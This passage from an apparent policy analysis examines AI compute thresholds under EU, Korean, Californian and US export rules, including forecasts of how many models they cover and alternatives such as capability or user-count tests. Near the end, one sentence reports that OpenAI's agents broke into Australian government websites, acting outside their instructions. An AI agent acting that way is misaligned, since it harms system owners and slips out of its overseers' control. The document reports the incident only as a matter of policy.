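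Lowering the cutoff would not close this gap on its own, because the decree's other two conditions would still apply. If MSIT reads either of them strictly, a cutoff of 10^25 might not cover any more developers.

The gap would matter most for a Korean model. If one of the state-supported teams trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Korean banks, hospitals and ministries and didn't offer it in Europe, no foreign regulator would require a safety assessment. High-impact rules would cover some of its uses, but nobody would have to examine the model as a whole. The cutoff would then protect a domestic developer, as in Min's argument, and Korean users would bear the risk.

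## Do thresholds change where frontier models are trained or released?

A developer that wanted to escape a compute-based duty could train its model in another country, keep the model out of the regulated market, or stop training before the cutoff. Training elsewhere doesn't help under the EU and Korean laws, because they apply to developers that serve those markets wherever the training happens. The other two options can work, but the developer gives up either the market or the additional training.

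### Duties that follow the market

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or trains the model. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas and sells access to it in Germany has the Article 55 duties, but it wouldn't have them if it trained the model in Paris and sold it only in Brazil.

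Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer leaving the EU market has to exclude the EU clearly and unequivocally. If another firm then builds the model into a product for EU customers, that firm counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties instead of the developer.

Under Article 4, the Korean Act has a broader reach abroad than the EU rule because it depends on an effect on Korean users or markets, not on a sale. For example, a developer could put an open model on a worldwide download site without targeting Korea, and Korean companies could then build products on it that reach millions of Korean users. Cooley notes an exception for national security.

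The American state laws reach even further in one respect. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used or intends to use, without mentioning where it trains or sells its models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, so a company based in New York could not have escaped it by selling only elsewhere.

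States can usually regulate what people sell within their borders even if the producer is elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Moving its computers to Nevada would therefore not exempt a developer from another state's AI law if it kept selling in that state, though it could still challenge the law on other grounds.

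ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that the Australian government also wants to impose safety duties on frontier AI companies that do business there. As more markets adopt such rules, a developer avoids less work by leaving any one of them, because it still has to do most of the same safety work for the others.

### A rule aimed at location

The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, was meant to influence where companies train frontier models. In the BIS announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries.

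It did this mainly with chip quotas. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, while countries such as China remained barred. The limits in the table applied to buyers everywhere else. The last column shows how long that many H100s would take to perform 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

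| Buyers in a middle-group country | Limit in H100s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A small order without a licence | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| All unapproved buyers in one country | 50,000 | 59 days |
| The same, after an agreement with the US government | 100,000 | 29 days |
| A company with national approval | 320,000 | 9 days |

So the quotas would not have prevented a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a middle-group country if one company obtained most of that country's chips. But they would have made it harder to keep up with the largest American clusters, which were already several times bigger than a whole country's basic quota.

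The Framework also limited where the big cloud companies could build data centres. A company that wanted a single approval to build them around the world had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. An American company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and those allied countries, including at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have put at most 70,000 in India, for example.

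The 10^26 cutoff determined when a company needed a licence to export a closed model's weights, the parameters that make up the trained model. The control also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so companies could not reliably avoid it by training overseas. But it exempted open models, closed models weaker than the best open one, and most exports by companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries. The chip quotas, rather than this cutoff, mainly determined where developers could train models.

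### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

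ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that those countries had objected strongly, as had the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The chipmakers had a commercial interest, but their argument that buyers might turn to China was plausible. The diplomatic complaint was also fair, since only some EU members were in the top group. The European Commission welcomed the withdrawal, saying that every member should be able to buy American chips without limits. The quotas never came into use, so nobody can tell whether they would have moved any training.

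A replacement took another 18 months. An early draft would have required foreign operators of clusters with 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. In January 2026, the department had loosened one control on China by starting to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

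The rule that formally replaced the Framework took effect on 19 November 2026. It removes the control on model weights, including the 10^26 cutoff, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It mainly targets remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a third country without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and about 20 other countries.

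That limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. If one Chinese developer rented all of them, it would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly 11 years to reach 10^26. Linked data centres count together, so splitting the chips between them doesn't avoid the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a customer.

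The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries for which exporters already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies building in those five countries are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS.

The rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in full. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and a bill to give it authority over such rentals has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore casts doubt on whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

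Still, the market in overseas computing power that the rule targets is good evidence that chip controls affect where companies train. Singapore-based Megaspeed International sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Export controls had made the best chips hard to obtain in China, so Chinese companies had a reason to rent them abroad. A safety duty that depends on where a model's customers are gives a developer no comparable reason to move its training.

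### Chips, power and capital

The United States had most of the world's large AI clusters before any compute threshold existed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 publicly documented systems, each of which had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started operating. The United States had about 70% of their total performance at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025. China's share fell from about 20% to 15% over the same period, after a peak of around 40% in early 2022 that may partly reflect gaps in the data.

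In March 2025 the American systems in the dataset had computing capacity equal to 850,000 H100s, the Chinese ones 110,000 and the EU ones 50,000. The dataset covers only 10–20% of global capacity, so a single large addition could change a country's share. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless consider the national figures broadly representative, having checked them against other data. A cluster's location also doesn't show who uses it, because a developer in Seoul can rent chips in Virginia.

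The White House and the EU negotiators chose their thresholds in late 2023, when the American lead was already large. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 began in August 2025, five months after the data end, so they can't have caused Europe's small share. Even if developers anticipated the duties, that gave them no reason to avoid building in Europe, because using a data centre in Texas would not exempt them.

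Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to companies that were already dominant in cloud computing and AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, and the United States also controls important parts of the chip supply chain. The sums involved are far larger than the cost of safety work. Colossus, xAI's cluster and the largest in the dataset, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. If electricity costs one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the yearly bill for a cluster of that size rises by:

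300,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.01 ≈ $26 million

That is nearly nine times the $3 million a year that a ten-person compliance team costs, and the developer would have to pay the team wherever it built the cluster.

If past growth continues, the leading cluster in 2030 will need about 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to divide training between several sites as a result. Google and OpenAI reportedly already trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A law that depended on where a model was trained would then need a rule for which site counted.

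New chip supplies can quickly change what a country's developers are able to train, as in Korea. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with about 260,000 chips: up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. If the government's 50,000 chips performed like B200s at 40% utilisation, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. A team in the sovereign AI project would need about three and a half years.

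The draft decree with the 10^26 cutoff had been public for seven weeks when Nvidia announced the deal, so the cutoff evidently didn't deter the buyers. The deal is a weak test of the cutoff's effect, though, because much of the hardware is for factories, cars and robots, and no Korean developer was close to the cutoff. Delivery also depends on one American supplier. After Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, the Korean deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had to give assurances that the chips would arrive as planned, ZDNet Korea reported.

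In his column, the Korea University professor 이 lists data, researchers and capital alongside chips as things a frontier developer needs. He warns that Korea may be spreading limited resources over too many teams to compete with the largest American and Chinese models. He doesn't mention the safety duties as an obstacle.

### Threats to leave California

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong.

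Wiener was right that a company could not have escaped the duties by moving its headquarters. It might still have moved for political reasons, either to punish the state or to be nearer friendlier politicians.

Because of the veto, the warnings were never tested. SB 53 is the nearest test, and no large developer is known to have left California because of it. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, endorsed the bill before it passed. A month after Governor Newsom signed it, California's attorney general announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state. But that commitment was part of an agreement over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI felt about SB 53.

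SB 53 is also much less strict than SB 1047 would have been, so the companies' decision to stay doesn't prove that every developer would have stayed under SB 1047, though it does make the earlier warnings look exaggerated.

Large-scale training had begun to leave California, or had never been there, for reasons other than SB 1047. xAI built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and started using it before the veto. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly supported the bill, so he is unlikely to have chosen Memphis to avoid it.

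### Models withheld from Europe and Korea

Leaving a market ends most of a developer's duties under these laws, so any effect of the thresholds should appear in withheld releases. Users in the EU and Korea have lost access to several AI products or had to wait for them, but the reasons given concerned other laws.

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
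| Meta's image-reading Llama models | Meta withheld them from the EU in 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act |
| DeepSeek's app | Unavailable for new downloads in South Korea from February to April 2025 | Korean privacy law |

Meta's decision is the most useful of these because we can compare it with the compute cutoff. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, in Europe and elsewhere. That month it also told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU.

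The largest of those models, released that September, had 90 billion parameters and was built on Llama 3.1 70B. By the usual formula, training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The image training added to that, but the total was still far below the compute used for the 405B model, which Europeans could already download. If Meta had been avoiding the compute rule, it would have withheld the 405B model first. Axios reported that the difficulty was privacy law, in particular whether Meta could train on European users' data.

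All four cases came before August 2025, when the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began. No developer appears to have publicly named that cutoff as its reason for withholding a model, though Kumar and Manning warned in 2025 that compute thresholds could make companies less willing to release models that fall within them, which is reasonable in theory. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but a developer can refuse the code without leaving the market.

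Companies' public explanations for delayed launches are imperfect evidence. A company that wants weaker regulation has a reason to blame the law for a delay it would have needed anyway. A company whose model failed a safety test might prefer to say nothing. Translation, a chip shortage or a contract can also delay a launch.

### Stopping just short of a line

French labour law offers the best-known evidence that companies stay small to avoid a threshold. At 50 employees, a company takes on many duties, including setting up a works council, sharing profits and preparing a formal plan for large layoffs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

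In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used this gap to estimate the cost of the duties, with data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They compared the actual number of firms of each size with the number expected without the threshold. The more firms that give up growth to stay below 50 employees, the more costly the duties must be. They concluded that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and that they reduced GDP by 3.4% if wages adjusted only partly, or by 0.9% if wages could fall freely.

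An AI developer just above the lower cutoff would have a similar incentive. If it cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24, it would save roughly $3 million in chip time at early-2024 prices, and perhaps another $3 million a year in compliance work. A benchmark score of 50% would fall by about one percentage point, based on the relationship that Mertens and colleagues found among the largest models. That trade might be worthwhile for a start-up, though it would also have to keep later updates small, because they count towards the total.

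A leading developer could not stay below 10^25 without using a tenth or less of its rivals' compute and letting its model fall visibly behind. Any clustering below the line should therefore come from smaller developers that would otherwise have been slightly above it.

Public estimates show no sign that developers are keeping models just below the EU's 10^25 cutoff. Epoch AI's figures put Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25, and GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25. A developer trying to avoid the duties would probably have used slightly less compute. But Epoch AI set out to list models above 10^25, so its list doesn't show how many stopped slightly below. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did, at 7.9 × 10^24, but one model isn't enough to show a pattern. Some of these developers, particularly those that sell mainly in China or Saudi Arabia, may also not have considered EU law.

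Measurement error would hide a cluster of models just below a threshold, even in a complete list. A French company can count its employees exactly, but Epoch AI's benchmark method gives compute estimates that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could easily put a model that really used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere from 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25.

There are also too few models to reliably distinguish a distortion from chance. If 20 models had known totals close to the cutoff and the distortion were as large as the one in France, about 14 would be below the cutoff and six above. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

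A developer might also under-report its compute without changing its training. In France, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu argued in a 2022 paper that some of the gap at 50 employees came from companies under-reporting their size. The EU's 30% margin for compute estimates leaves room for similar under-reporting.

The European Commission can't answer the question from its own records either. Providers notify it when they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a company that cuts its training run to 9.9 × 10^24 doesn't file a notice. A company that trains a larger model but never offers it in Europe doesn't file one either. To show that a company deliberately stopped short of the threshold, an investigator would need the training plan from before the cut, which only the developer has.

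## Should the number rise over time, and would another test do better?

A fixed cutoff covers more models every year. The largest developers keep increasing their training compute, smaller ones pass the cutoff later as chips get cheaper, and a model that has passed it stays above it. A developer that trims a training run to stay just below 10^25 FLOP will therefore probably face the same choice again with its next model.

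### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning estimated how quickly the count will grow. They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth of training compute in Epoch AI's data, and 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply and use. They gave the forecast three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

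Kumar and Manning then divided each year's training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, and those in the next tenfold band used nearly 9%. The pattern had been similar since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. They also assumed the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's total. For each size band, they drew models at random until the band's compute ran out, then counted how many were above each cutoff. They repeated this 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

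The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of figures count all models released by the end of the year. The last column counts only models released that year that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models near the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
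| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above 10^26 is about the same as the number above 10^25 roughly two years earlier: 24 in 2026 against 23 in 2024, and 81 in 2028 against 77 in 2026. So if a regulator raises a cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26, it will cover as many models as before after about two years.

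The forecast fits the early counts for the lower cutoff. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, one more than the forecast, and 33 by mid-2025. There is less evidence for the higher cutoff. Epoch AI's list had two models above 10^26 in mid-2025, one of them based on a speculative estimate, while the forecast for the end of that year was 3 to 11. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count for 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU cutoff in the coming months, roughly as many as Kumar and Manning forecast for the year.

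Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023, and their ranges contained every actual count. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this result supports it less than a test on new data would. The results also depend heavily on the largest model's share of compute, which has varied widely from year to year.

A count of models doesn't translate directly into a regulator's workload. The forecast may be too low, because Epoch AI's data leave out less notable models and a firm that modifies a model can take on duties too. It could instead be too high, because it includes image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose models, and models that companies offer only in China. One developer can also have many models. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and at that ratio 165 models would come from about 60.

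### A cutoff that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning's alternative is a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run so far. A regulator could announce every three months that the rules cover any new model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Raising the fraction to about a third would cut that to 6 to 8, and lowering it to about a thirtieth would increase it to between 20 and 24.

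The number of covered models stays steady only while the largest training run keeps growing. In 2024, when Kumar and Manning estimate that the largest model used slightly less compute than the previous year's, the same rule would have covered about 31 models. If a power shortage held back the leading developers, their rivals would catch up and the rule would again cover more models.

A relative cutoff can be applied before training, like a fixed one, but only if the regulator knows the largest training-compute total. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, the largest on the mid-2025 list, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the cutoff at 4.6 × 10^25. If the true total were half that, the cutoff would be twice as high as it should be. One company could also exempt its competitors by training a much bigger model, even though their models would still be just as useful to an attacker. Kumar and Manning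 accept that the choice between a fixed and a relative cutoff depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders.

On the mid-2025 estimates, a relative cutoff would be 4.6 × 10^25 and would cover xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which are American. It would also give a country that is catching up longer protection than a fixed cutoff would. If SK Telecom's training compute grew fivefold a year, the company would reach Korea's fixed cutoff in about 2.4 years, but it would never reach a relative one if the leaders' compute grew at the same rate.

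### Who can change the numbers

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within a set period. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

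South Korea's figure is in the Enforcement Decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. Replacing compute with another test would mean amending the Act, because Article 32 refers to cumulative training compute. California's figure is in SB 53, so only the legislature can change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

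Only the EU has come close to changing its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in July 2025 that the Commission was planning an update and would brief national governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That is more direct evidence of a protective motive than anything public about Korea's choice of 10^26. But not everyone who wanted a revision had that motive. The experts who supported one included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about AI risks.

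The Commission then left the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments it proposed in November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, the trade group that also objects to Korea's cutoff, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although EU governments had asked for one.

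The EU AI Act amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. No delegated act seems to have changed the 10^25 figure since. Korea's figure was also unchanged in mid-November, when ZDNet Korea described the three conditions for the safety duties.

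### The case for raising the line

Regulators have limited staff. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Taiwanese reporters in September 2026 that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 in the next few years and that nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them, according to United Daily News (2026). His figure is near the top of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, says that evaluating the models is getting harder and takes expertise and time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026).

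But the Commission can set priorities without changing the threshold. A long list of models would strain it mainly if it tried to examine every model equally closely. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidelines on how outside evaluators should test those models. Providers must assess their own models, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to repeat every assessment. Meyers and colleagues expect the number of providers to remain manageable.

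The argument about small developers is stronger. Heim and Koessler point out that as computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, less wealthy developers cross a fixed threshold, and the same duties burden them more. If computation keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, the chip time for a training run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $1.4 million in 2031, less than half the yearly cost of a ten-person compliance team.

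A modest increase in the cutoff would exempt most of the smaller developers. The table applies three possible EU cutoffs to the model with the highest estimated training compute from each developer on the mid-2025 list.

| EU cutoff | Still covered | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu | Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco |
| 5 × 10^25 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI; Google is on the line | The six above, plus Meta and Zhipu |
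| 10^26 | xAI, Anthropic | The eight above, plus OpenAI and Google |

Tripling the threshold would be enough to give France and Germany what they wanted for Mistral, their best-known model developer. Raising it further to 10^26 would help only foreign companies, although OpenAI and Google have probably trained models above that level by now.

### The case for holding or lowering it

Better algorithms are also a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler therefore think it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. They would raise it if models above it turned out to pose little risk, and would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand attacks.

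A single compute cutoff cannot keep both the number of models it covers and the capability of a model at the cutoff constant. To keep the number of covered models roughly constant, a regulator would have to raise the cutoff about tenfold every two years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model just below the new cutoff would then be as capable as one trained with 90 times the old cutoff's compute using the old methods. At that rate of improvement, the regulator would have to lower the cutoff to one-ninth of its original level over the same two years to keep capability constant.

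The EU AI Act supports raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and Article 51(3) ties the threshold to the state of the art. A higher threshold would also do less harm in the EU than in Korea, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model that fell below it, a power Korea currently lacks. Raising Korea's threshold of 10^26 would not relieve its own developers of any obligations.

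Lowering Korea's cutoff would affect foreign developers long before Korean ones. It would have to fall to about 10^24, the line Hacker wanted for the EU, to cover SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, and their models would also have to meet the decree's other two conditions.

### Regulating the company

The other possible tests measure the company, the finished model or its audience. They become available at different times, and some would affect Korean developers much sooner than training compute does.

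| Test | When a regulator can use it | Korean developers it might catch now |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Before training, from last year's accounts | SK Telecom, Naver and the LG group |
| Spending on AI research | Before training, from budgets and accounts | Depends on the amount and on how the law counts state-supplied chips |
| Measured capabilities | Late in training at the earliest | State-backed teams, if they get close to the world's best models |
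| Number of users | After release | Companies with popular services, such as Naver |

California and New York use revenue to narrow a rule that starts with compute. In Korea, a test based on revenue alone would shift the burden towards large domestic groups. SK Telecom and Naver each earned more than 10 trillion won (about $6.8 billion) in 2024, mostly from businesses other than AI models, so both would have duties although no model of theirs is known to reach even 10^25. A foreign start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would have no duties, however powerful the model it was training.

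A trigger based on spending on AI research and development would cover that start-up. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan discuss this kind of trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They argue for regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced models, because the risks depend on how a company operates as well as on the features of any one model. For instance, a company with poor security can lose the parameters of several models in one theft.

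A firm-level rule would also avoid some counting problems. OpenAI would have had the same duties for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, and a company would still be covered if it distilled a large model into a small one. But a small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered, and a large one might have extra duties for products that pose little risk.

Spending is also harder to verify than revenue. Companies would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as AI research. A regulator in Seoul can inspect a Korean company's books more easily than a Californian one's, which would add to the Korean industry's complaint about reverse discrimination. State support, however, could work in favor of Korea's sovereign AI teams, whose accounts would understate what their models cost unless the law added the value of state-supplied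 chips.

### Testing the model

A capability test comes closest to measuring the risks the laws address. Evaluators could check, for example, whether a model can break into a realistic computer network without help, and the safety duties would apply if it succeeded often enough. Article 51(1) already makes measured capability the main legal test in the EU, where compute only creates a presumption of high capability.

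The Commission has been slow to develop the law's systemic-risk criteria. The February 2026 note made the compute threshold a priority and listed the criteria among the items to set aside, though possibly not for the whole year. Meyers and colleagues expect classification to become more sophisticated as the Commission gains experience. That will take longer if the Commission keeps updating the compute threshold and puts off the criteria that could make it less important.

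Evaluators can test partly trained versions of a model, but they get reliable results only near the end of training, when the developer has already spent the money and has parameters that someone could steal. Heim and Koessler therefore rule out capability tests as a first filter for now. A simpler rule must first determine which developers have to run them. Tests can also understate a model's capabilities if evaluators give it poor tools or too few attempts, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason not to test thoroughly.

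Of these tests, measured capability is in principle the fairest between domestic and foreign developers, since it depends on neither nationality nor budget. It would address CCIA's complaint that efficient Chinese models escape a compute threshold. If set near the frontier, a capability test could also cover Korean developers, such as a sovereign AI team that came close to the world's best models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute cutoff. But the tests would have to work equally well in Korean and English, or they would underrate models trained mainly for Korean users.

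### Counting the users

Meyers and colleagues prefer a simple threshold based on the number of users to one based on compute. They argue that risk grows with the number of people exposed, that users are easier to count than FLOP, and that companies would find user counts much harder to manipulate. The test also doesn't depend on how developers build their models, so new training methods wouldn't make it obsolete.

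A test based on the number of users works well for harms that grow with an audience, such as bad medical advice or manipulation, but badly for a model that helps one customer attack a power grid. Nobody can count users before release, so the test can't trigger duties to protect a new model against theft or assess the risks of using it internally. Developers of open models don't know how many people run downloaded copies. A developer that sells other businesses access to a closed model may know how many customers it has but not how many people use those customers' products.

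Heim and Koessler would use the number of users alongside compute, to cover the most widely used models as well as the most capable. Such a test would probably favour Mistral in Europe, where American chatbots have far more users. In Korea it could cover both OpenAI and Naver. The Act already uses the number of Korean users to determine which foreign companies need a domestic representative, so MSIT would have some basis for such a test.

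### Choosing models case by case

On 3 August 2026, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed a bill to let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 reports that the sponsors thought the existing law lacked an adequate system for managing such models or responding to the cyber threats they create. The bill was one of nine amendments to the AI Basic Act proposed in about six weeks. None of the amendments 안 describes would change the 10^26 threshold.

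Designation would fill the largest gap in the Korean rule by reaching dangerous models below the cutoff, including Korean ones. But the government would first have to learn about the danger, probably from an incident, a foreign regulator or the developer itself, so designation would usually apply later than a compute cutoff would. Designation also gives the government more discretion. If the first five designated models were all American while a similar Korean one stayed off the list, CCIA would have a much stronger discrimination case than it has against the 10^26 cutoff. Published criteria and a right to challenge the decision, both of which the EU has, would reduce that risk.

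Another of the nine bills, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others, concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. It would require companies to set limits in advance on what an agent may do and to manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would depend on how people use a model, so they could apply to small Korean developers as well as large American ones.

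Australia has not yet chosen a test. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies doing business there, and create a new regulator to oversee them. ZDNet Korea reported that the law's start date and the companies it covers would be decided at later stages. The government had judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate after the company's agents broke into government websites, and it wants to detect sooner when agents act outside their instructions.

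That is a reason to prefer a capability test, with compute or company size deciding who has to take it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has no Australian developer, so a cutoff at either 10^25 or 10^26 would initially bind only foreign companies. The choice between the two cutoffs would mainly affect how many of those companies Australia had to supervise.
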